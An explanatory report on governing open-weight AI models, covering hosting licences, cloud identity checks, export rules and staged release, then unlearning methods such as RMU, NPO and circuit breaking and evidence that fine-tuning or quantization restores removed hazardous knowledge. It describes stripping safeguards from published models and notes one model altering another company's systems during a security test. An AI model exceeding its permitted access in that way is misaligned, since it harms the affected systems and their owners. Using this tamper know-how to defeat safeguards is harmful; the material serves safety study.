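Kimi K3's licence gives Moonshot some influence over the companies that sell access to the model. A company with revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement before reselling K3 as a cloud service. Webster and Xu call this threshold "comically low", because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Companies that only use K3 internally don't need an agreement.

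Moonshot seems to want a share of the revenue, and Webster and Xu mention no duty to verify users. But a developer could add such a duty to an agreement of this kind and end the contract with any host that ignored it. This would restore some of the control lost by publishing the weights, though only over hosts that respect the licence, not over a criminal group running its own copy.

The contracts also make hosts easier for governments to regulate. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the US government forbid companies to download and use open weights, because the download could count as an exempt transfer of information. But an American host that signs a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with a Chinese company. Webster and Xu expect that sanctions, or a Commerce Department rule against risky transactions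 with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, would apply much more clearly to that deal.

### Checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers can check the identities of people who run or fine-tune a model on rented chips. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for such checks led to a broader one by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024). In *Governing Through the Cloud*, they argue that providers should secure their data centres, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. They compare these duties to those of airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records on them and sometimes deny boarding.

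Providers already have billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a model or just running one, and how much computation the job takes. But a provider cannot see what the training data contains without access to the customer's files. It might know that a customer trained a model on two chips for 17 hours, but not whether the texts were clinical notes or virology papers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers may also disguise their work or move it to countries with less oversight.

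The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. It would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to set up a Customer Identification Program to verify foreign customers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). Providers would also have to report transactions that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks.

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders. Donald Trump's January 2021 order called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and Joe Biden's October 2023 order extended them to resellers and added the reports on AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for those reports but left his own order in place. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the proposal as not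 enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

Even if the department adopted the rule, it would not apply to American customers. Heim and colleagues propose to include them, but only those who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. This limit makes the scheme much cheaper and less intrusive because it covers few companies, but it also excludes nearly everyone who might fine-tune an open model for harmful purposes.

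### Why computing thresholds miss fine-tuning

Biden's order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. This makes it possible to estimate the size of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens:

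6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An attacker could repeat this run almost eight million times before reaching the reporting threshold. Pretraining the same model on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, which is still less than 1/4,000 of the threshold. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on the same texts would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/50,000 of the threshold. It would take even fewer if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do.

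A threshold of 10²⁶ operations can identify a company that trains a new frontier model, but not a person who removes the safeguards from a published one. Lowering the threshold to 10¹⁹ would also cover much ordinary work, such as a hospital adapting a model to its records. To catch harmful fine-tuning, a cloud provider would have to verify every customer who rents suitable chips, however few, and would still need a way to tell which customers intended harm.

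### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in South-East Asia grew to meet this demand.

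WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant exception to the department's earlier guidance that export rules do not cover cloud computing. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries.

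BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's KYC checks, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls its customers, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers can't simply say that they knew nothing. If the data centre refuses to provide the KYC information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that want American chips therefore have a strong reason to find out who their customers are.

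This rule has more force than the 2024 proposal, which never took effect, but it serves a different purpose. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised it for helping to protect America's lead in AI. The rule concerns the nationality of companies, so a data centre operator can comply without asking what its customers do or verifying the identity of an individual from Ohio or Norway.

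The rule's computing-power threshold is also too high to be useful for catching misuse of open models. BIS set it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. O'Brien and colleagues used two processors for their attacks. At full theoretical speed, 750 H100s could perform all the operations in one of those attacks in under 20 seconds.

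### The case for staged release

A developer has the most control over access just before it publishes the weights, and a staged release uses this period to widen access in steps. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened it to more users and made it available through an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, but some of them work for Z.AI, and they do not report what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything as a result.

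The early stages give defenders time to prepare. For example, if a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, security teams can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have it. Identity checks work normally in this phase because the model is still on the developer's servers. The developer can also decide not to release the weights.

Staged release only postpones the risk if everyone eventually gets the weights, whereas tiered release can keep some restrictions permanently. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards, and suspending release for more dangerous ones. Vetted researchers might get the weights while everyone else uses an API. A developer could also reserve the full model for verified users and publish a version with less hazardous knowledge. In *Beyond the Binary*,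 Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also reject a simple choice between open and closed release. Any tier that receives the full weights has to remain small, however, because each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak.

These options sacrifice some of the benefits of openness. A vetted researcher can still examine a model for flaws, but a clinic that may not send patient data elsewhere needs a copy on its own computers, as does anyone without a reliable internet connection. Restrictions also achieve less if a similar model is already freely available. Tse and colleagues accept that a new open model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that people can already get cheaply. The case for restricting a model is strongest when it is clearly more capable than earlier open models.

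### US policy on open weights in 2026

Governments could require developers to release models in stages, or require hosting sites to verify users. The US government considered restrictions on open models in the summer of 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter opposing restrictions, Kommersant reports. The signatories warned that these could weaken competition and drive development abroad without guaranteeing safety.

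Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in the debate, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

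On 4 August, White House officials showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. During a 30-day review, companies would keep detailed logs of who has access to the model. The framework applies only to closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). However, officials told the industry that they were considering extending it to open models, Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the text.

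MacCarthy finds the exemption hard to justify. Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, and MacCarthy thinks that version should face the same scrutiny. But a voluntary framework would probably not have covered the most widely used open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

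In November, US officials were considering making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The government had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company, and it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Airbnb, which the plan would affect, said it runs its few Chinese models only through approved providers in the US.

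Two Republican committee chairs in the House wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 November, a White House official nevertheless reaffirmed the administration's strong support for open weights (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to such models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). None of these proposals would verify who downloads a model or what they do with it.

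### Whether national limits only move users abroad

Critics of national limits argue that people would switch to foreign models. According to an essay on the policy forum Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build a frontier model and will build on whatever open models they can get. If American companies stopped publishing theirs, more of these users would choose Chinese ones. Figures from OpenRouter suggest that many already do. Price is a further incentive, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, according to the congressional report that Uren discusses.

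According to another essay on Just Security, US export controls on open models would force developers to introduce KYC checks, which would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the country. Faced with the June order against it, Anthropic could disable its models when it was unable to verify its users' nationality, but the developer of an open model could not disable copies already in circulation.

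MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that determined people can still get, including pirated films and images of child abuse. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, where most companies and ordinary users would not want to look for them. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach companies and servers abroad, so he wants the US to seek an agreement with China. He thinks the US would have more influence in those talks if it required every model to meet its safety rules before entering the American market.

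His argument is convincing for companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, but weaker for the few people who would use a model to build a weapon, since they are already prepared to break much more serious laws. A ban could still make their work harder if they depended on a hosting site or a cloud provider. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. How many chokepoints remain depends largely on the size of the model. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, so few people can run it without renting servers from a company that could check their identity, but a model with 6.9 billion parameters fits on a single good graphics card.

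## How unlearning removes knowledge from a trained model

Someone who runs a small model on their own graphics card never has to pass an identity check, so only safeguards in the weights can affect them. Unlearning is an attempt to add such a safeguard by training the finished model a little further. Li and colleagues, who published the best-known method together with WMDP in 2024, recommended unlearning mainly for closed models, because their developers can repeat the procedure if a customer's fine-tuning brings hazardous knowledge back. The developer of an open-weight model can apply it only before release.

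### The objective

The developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Training then looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

F(θ) + λ · R(θ)

θ stands for all the model's weights. F is the forget loss, which falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. R is the retain loss, which rises as the model's behaviour on the retain set changes or deteriorates. The developer chooses λ, which is zero or more and sets how much the retain loss counts. The model loses knowledge it should have kept if λ is too small, and hardly forgets anything if λ is too large.

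*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes twelve methods with this formula. The methods differ mainly in how they define F. The forget set for biology is usually the research papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected documents from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept the most relevant passages. The usual retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

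### Deleting personal data and refusing requests

Research on unlearning began with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar Californian law give people a right to have their data deleted, which is difficult if a model has memorised it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the strict definition from this setting: an unlearned model should behave as if it had never been trained on the deleted data. Retraining from scratch would achieve this, but it usually costs too much.

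Researchers can check this standard on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. They fine-tune a model on all the biographies, use unlearning to remove some, and compare the result with a model that never saw the removed ones. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a question about the name of a geology author born in Karachi. The correct answer is Hina Ameen, but the model that had never seen her biography fluently and confidently answered "Raza Ali". A perfectly unlearned model would behave the same way.

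Developers can't make this comparison for hazardous knowledge in an ordinary model, because they often don't know which pretraining texts the model learned it from. They therefore try to make hazardous answers improbable while changing as little else as possible, wherever the knowledge came from. McKinney and colleagues call this output suppression. Li and colleagues also require the method to work without seeing the WMDP questions, so it has to remove a whole field of knowledge using only a sample of texts.

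Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in place, so a user who gets past the refusal gets the answer. Unlearning aims to leave the model with nothing useful to give even then. In practice the two overlap, since Fan and colleagues include among unlearning methods several that train a model to reply "I don't know", or something similar, to questions about the forget set.

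### Gradient ascent

The simplest method is to run ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. Training normally adjusts the weights to make each text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make it less probable. Its forget loss is:

F(θ) = average of log p(y | x) over the forget set

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to a passage y after a prompt x. The logarithm is about −2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and −9.2 for 0.0001, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the training has no end point.

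In ordinary training, updates shrink as the model's predictions improve. In gradient ascent, they grow as the model stops predicting a token, because the gradient that lowers the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting improves for a short time, but general performance soon drops to zero and the model writes gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Adding a retain loss usually helps, and the combined method, gradient difference, is still a common baseline.

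### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the pressure on passages that the model has already forgotten. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answers, which are the passages in the forget set:

F(θ) = average of (2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ), where r = p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

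The original model gave the passage the probability p₀(y | x), so r is 1 at the start and falls as the model forgets. The developer sets β, a positive number. This loss cannot fall below zero, unlike the loss for gradient ascent.

Differentiating the NPO formula gives the gradient-ascent update for each passage multiplied by 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ). With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the passage is a tenth as probable as before, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. As β approaches zero, the factor stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

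Fan and colleagues tried values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even values this small can greatly reduce the pressure, because r compares the probabilities of whole passages, which can fall by a very large factor. If each of 500 tokens becomes half as probable, r is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and β = 0.01 reduces the pressure to 6% of its original level. If a passage becomes only a hundred times less probable, the pressure is still 77% of its original level at β = 0.1.

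In theory, negative preference optimization (NPO) moves a model toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. Zhang and colleagues report that on the TOFU benchmark, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when unlearning half the training data or more, while earlier methods struggled at 10%.

### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method from the WMDP paper, changes how the model processes hazardous text internally, without directly training it on which words to predict. When a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. RMU makes these vectors useless for hazardous texts and keeps them the same for ordinary ones. It has two losses:

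F(θ) = average of ‖h(t) − c · u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

R(θ) = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set

The vector h(t) is the model's activation for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the activation of a frozen copy of the original model at the same layer. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training. The number c sets the length of the target vector c · u. The double bars with a 2 mean a vector's squared length, which is the sum of the squares of its entries.

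Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous text contains tokens A and B, and an ordinary text contains token C:

| Token | Original activation | Activation after some training |
|---|---|---|
| A (hazardous) | (2, −1) | (5, 6) |
| B (hazardous) | (−1, 2) | (4, 7) |
| C (ordinary) | (1, 3) | (1.2, 2.9) |

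At the start, the squared distance from A to the target is (2 − 6)² + (−1 − 8)² = 97, and for B it is 85. The forget loss is their average, 91. The retain loss is zero because C has not moved. After some training, A and B are each at a squared distance of 5 from the target, so the forget loss is 5. C has moved slightly, so the retain loss is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. With λ = 100, the total loss has fallen from 91 to 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10.

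If moving A and B all the way to (6, 8) pushed C to (1.4, 2.7), the forget loss would be zero, but the retain loss would be 0.25 and the total 25. Training minimises the total, so the earlier weights, with a total of 10, would be a better solution than complete forgetting.

A and B were 4.2 apart and are now 1.4 apart, so later layers receive almost the same vector for two different hazardous tokens. The vectors are also about three and a half times as long as before. Li and colleagues found that longer activations in early layers are difficult for later layers to process.

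RMU computes its losses at a single layer and updates only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. Its developers concede that, because only three layers change, RMU may obscure the knowledge more than remove it.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, which Fan and colleagues list as representation rerouting, also disrupts activations but has no fixed target. It makes the activations on harmful texts point in a different direction from the original ones:

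F(θ) = average of cos(h(t), h₀(t)) over the tokens t in harmful texts

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. The cosine starts at 1, and training pushes it down to 0, while a retain loss limits changes to the activations on ordinary texts.

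Token A from the example started at (2, −1). Moving it to (1, 2) makes the cosine zero, since 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. The vector (3, 6) would also work because length doesn't affect the cosine. Token B, which started at (−1, 2), could move to (2, 1), so the two tokens don't have to end up close together as they do in RMU. The methods still have similar effects, since RMU moved A to (5, 6), which has a cosine of only 0.23 with the original vector.

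Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of harmful text, so unlike removing facts from the weights, it can also help when the harmful information comes from outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that were given a document containing the answer. Casper and colleagues report that circuit breaking was an effective defence in this case, as long as nobody had tampered with the model.

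### Scores at release

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three models in 2024. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and conversational ability with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the model's replies:

| Test (before → after RMU) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
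| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| MMLU | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU lowered scores on hazardous-knowledge questions to near the 25% expected from guessing and reduced MMLU by at most two points. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, which removed the most biology knowledge of the three, left a biology score of 43.8% and reduced MMLU to 51.2% and MT-Bench to 1.43.

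Li and colleagues also checked whether the answers were still present inside the model. They trained a simple classifier on half of the questions to predict the right choice from the model's activations. It did only slightly better than chance on the other half. They also ran an automated search for prompts to extract an answer, which succeeded against the original Yi-34B within 50 steps. Against the unlearned version, the search still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. But the search was tested on only one question from each field, so it is weak evidence about the other questions.

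All three biology scores with RMU are below the 39.91% scored by O'Brien and colleagues' most strictly filtered model. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that RMU also disrupts a model's ability to reason about answer choices on these subjects.

### Answers in the model's own words

Unlearning methods with similar multiple-choice scores for forgetting can still differ greatly. Fan and colleagues applied twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 125 training steps for each. RMU and NPO looked about equally good at forgetting, with scores of 27% and 28% on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. But on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, the model scored 60% after RMU and 46% after NPO.

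The team then had the models answer WMDP questions in their own words, and a second model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer:

| Method | Share of replies that imply the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% |
| Gradient difference | 3% |
| NPO | 2% |
| RMU | 16% |
| Circuit breaking | 18% |
| ELM, which imitates a novice's answers | 38% |

A larger judge and GPT-4o-mini ranked the methods similarly. RMU's multiple-choice score is close to chance, but the model still correctly answered about one question in six without answer choices. Guessing is much harder in that format, so some of the knowledge was probably still accessible before anyone tried to restore it by fine-tuning.

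The NPO model had partly lost the ability to write, which makes its 2% less impressive than it looks. When asked about a risk in synthesising viral genomes, it kept repeating a meaningless fragment. The RMU model's reply was also nonsense, but it was made of real words. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had pushed the scores for all four multiple-choice letters far down, below those of various junk tokens, while RMU had mostly changed the letters' order. The NPO model was also much worse than the RMU model at following instructions and solving maths problems, which have nothing to do with biology.

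Fan and colleagues rank RMU as the best compromise among the twelve methods when they average forgetting and usefulness over both kinds of test. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports slightly lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. These are multiple-choice results from the method's inventors, and RMU's WMDP scores were already so close to chance that a further drop is weak evidence of more forgetting.

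All of these tests used models far smaller than Kimi K3. They show that unlearning can suppress knowledge of a subject in a model that runs on a single graphics card, but not how well it works on the largest open models, which may contain more knowledge and use it in more ways.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

RMU lowers the average MMLU score only slightly, but it causes larger losses in particular subjects. Li and colleagues found that after RMU, Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Because MMLU covers 57 subjects, a 30-point drop in each of two subjects, with no change in the others, would lower an equally weighted average by only about one point, which is what Zephyr-7B lost overall.

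The retain set is part of the problem. Training on Wikipedia articles about history or sport doesn't teach the model to separate ordinary virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets of harmless biology and cybersecurity texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because texts so close to the forget set taught the model some of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

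A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack also need some of the same knowledge, such as how viruses replicate and how laboratories measure their properties. Li and colleagues tried to remove expert-level virology while leaving general biology intact, but a model represents the two in related ways. They did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

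Cybersecurity is harder still, because a security team has to understand how an attack works before it can test its own systems, and often uses the same tools as a criminal. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions mainly about offensive knowledge, but they acknowledge that unlearning it may harm defenders as much as attackers. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity as an open question for pretraining data filtering too.

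Li and colleagues suggest tiered release, in which ordinary users get the unlearned model and approved security professionals and virologists use the full one through an API. But if a developer published only the unlearned weights, a hospital that needs to run a model on its own computers would get the one that is worse at security. The hospital would probably use it as it is, while an attacker might restore the missing knowledge, so legitimate users would bear most of the loss.

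### Gauss-Newton unlearning

In February 2026, McKinney and colleagues published K-FADE, a method meant to reduce this damage. Most methods estimate the effect on the retain set from a small batch of texts at each step, so they can miss damage elsewhere. K-FADE first uses a large sample of the retain set to measure how much different changes to the weights affect the model's predictions. It then avoids the changes that affect them most.

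The measure of damage is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ. For a small change δ in the weights, the divergence on the retain set is approximately ½ δᵀGδ. G is a matrix, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, that records how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the weights, alone and in combination. K-FADE updates the weights as follows:

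new θ = θ + η · G⁻¹g

The vector g is the direction in which the probability of the forget-set answers falls fastest. Multiplying it by G⁻¹, the inverse of G, shrinks the parts that would most disturb the retain set. The number η sets the step size.

Suppose a model has two weights, and changing either one reduces hazardous answers equally, so that g is (1, 1). The first weight has a sensitivity of 100 and the second a sensitivity of 1. A Gauss-Newton step with η = 1 changes the weights by (0.01, 1). An ordinary gradient step with the same effect on the forget set would change both by 0.505. In arbitrary units, the ordinary step disturbs the retain set by ½ × (100 × 0.505² + 0.505²) ≈ 12.9. The Gauss-Newton step disturbs it by ½ × (100 × 0.01² + 1²) ≈ 0.5, about 25 times less.

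For a model with seven billion weights, G would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. McKinney and colleagues approximate it by treating each weight matrix separately and describing its part of G with two much smaller matrices. They change only four of the model's layers. The procedure took eight large steps, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, and ran on a single high-end processor. For cybersecurity, they could include harmless texts on the same subject in the retain set.

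They compared K-FADE with RMU and ELM on Zephyr-7B. The last column shows the average KL divergence from the original model on 30,000 everyday instructions:

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
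| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

K-FADE, RMU and ELM remove the targeted knowledge about equally well, and K-FADE's MMLU score is no better than RMU's. But K-FADE changes the model's predictions in ordinary use little more than half as much as RMU does. It also scores better than RMU on MT-Bench, though not clearly better than ELM. K-FADE's inventors made these measurements themselves, and they did not test the model's answers to WMDP questions in its own words, where Fan and colleagues found the largest differences.

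The replies that changed most also show how the side effects differ. ELM altered nearly every reply a little and made the model so much worse at programming that even simple C programs led to irrelevant answers. RMU left most replies alone but turned some into gibberish, especially those about viruses, hacking and cybersecurity. K-FADE did this too, but more of the damage was in cell biology, virology and genetics.

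On TOFU, K-FADE came much closer than earlier methods to matching a model that had never seen the deleted biographies. But when asked which genre Hina Ameen writes in, the unlearned model produced garbled variations of her name, while the model that had never seen her biography answered "horror".

McKinney and colleagues say K-FADE is not an effective defence for open-weight models, because fine-tuning can reverse it. They found that adding K-FADE's weight change again after fine-tuning restores much of its effect. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API could do this for every customer at little expense.

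## Whether unlearned knowledge returns after fine-tuning

McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can reverse K-FADE, and the same is true of most unlearning methods. Casper and colleagues write that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the leading methods. These results alone do not show whether the attackers recovered knowledge hidden in the model or taught it to the model again.

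### Testing for hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell the two apart. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, the weights should look no different, apart from random variation, from those of a model whose training texts had said 1949. In symbols:

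I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer to the question, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero if even a perfect analysis of the weights would give no hint of the answer.

An attack can estimate how much information remains in a model's weights after unlearning. The tester collects facts that are independent of each other, so that knowing all but one doesn't help anyone guess the last. For example, learning the year of the first Moon landing doesn't reveal when the World Health Organization began. After applying unlearning to all the facts, the tester fine-tunes the model on four fifths of them and asks about the remaining fifth. If the model can now answer, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes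 information from LLM weights* that the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, which only helps if it still has the information.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of questions: the years of major twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions, and the birthdays of invented people. They taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning, but it already knew the other facts from pretraining. In each run, they fine-tuned the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 held-out ones. They ran every test twice, with a different held-out group each time.

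The study applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Each method's strength was set so that the model's score on knowledge it should keep fell by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain sentences and the later fine-tuning used multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

All three methods failed on knowledge from pretraining. After at most six passes over the 628 questions, the unlearned models' scores on the held-out facts were at least 88% of the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. This is a good control because some of the gain could come from getting better at multiple-choice tests. The published RMU version of Zephyr-7B also regained most of its lost accuracy.

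The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70%, then 88% of that is about 62%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which would count as a recovery rate of 36%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model has still regained about 81% of what the original had.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's score on ordinary knowledge fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still brought back the historical dates. The need to preserve the model's other abilities is therefore not the only reason these methods fail.

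The birthdays were an exception. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers was below 35%, not far above what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning, such as the birthdays, is more superficial and so easier to erase. They tested only one set of this kind, but the result suggests that a method that performs well on TOFU may do worse on knowledge from pretraining, because models also learn TOFU's invented biographies by fine-tuning.

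### How far to trust the recovery tests

Feng, Xu and colleagues object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model. This objection applies to attacks that train on documents containing the answers, but less to Deeb and Roger's test, provided that the facts it uses are independent. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by fine-tuning a model not previously trained on any of them, and its score on the held-out birthdays never exceeded 31.2%. Independence is harder to guarantee for WMDP questions, since several may rely on the same biological knowledge.

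Multiple-choice scores may also overstate how much useful knowledge an attacker can recover. According to *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an analysis on LessWrong, only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers to WMDP questions seemed genuine. In the rest, the model contradicted itself or produced degenerate text. Even that share of genuine answers means that much of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

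Deeb and Roger's test can also miss facts that remain in the model. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some of them might not reveal the rest, and the tester would wrongly conclude that they were gone. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence than failing it. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

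### Inventors' claims and outside tests

Inventors claim that their defences resist training on thousands of examples, while Casper and colleagues put the limit under outside attack at several hundred steps. These figures are closer than they look, because one counts examples and the other counts training steps. At 64 examples per step, 500 steps use 32,000 examples. An inventor and an outside tester can therefore run attacks of similar size and still reach opposite conclusions, because the outsider has tried different attacks or repeated the same one more often.

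Even methods designed to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that when a technique does withstand repeated fine-tuning, the model usually loses much of its general knowledge and fluency.

Fine-tuning can undo some safeguards even without hazardous data, as it did with circuit breaking when O'Brien and colleagues trained on Wikipedia articles. The cost of high-quality hazardous data, which they hoped would deter attackers, does not protect a model with such a safeguard.

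### Why unlearning is shallow

The leading explanation is that unlearning blocks access to the knowledge with a small change and leaves the knowledge itself in place. RMU, for example, updates only three layers. The training objective encourages small changes because lowering the probability of hazardous answers is enough to satisfy the forget loss, and the retain loss penalises larger changes that might disturb anything else.

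Some evidence comes from models that were not fine-tuned after unlearning. Many users quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization* reports that this can bring back unlearned knowledge, and suggests this happens because unlearning changes the weights too little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.812 to 0.809, rounding to one decimal place erases the change, because both values become 0.8.

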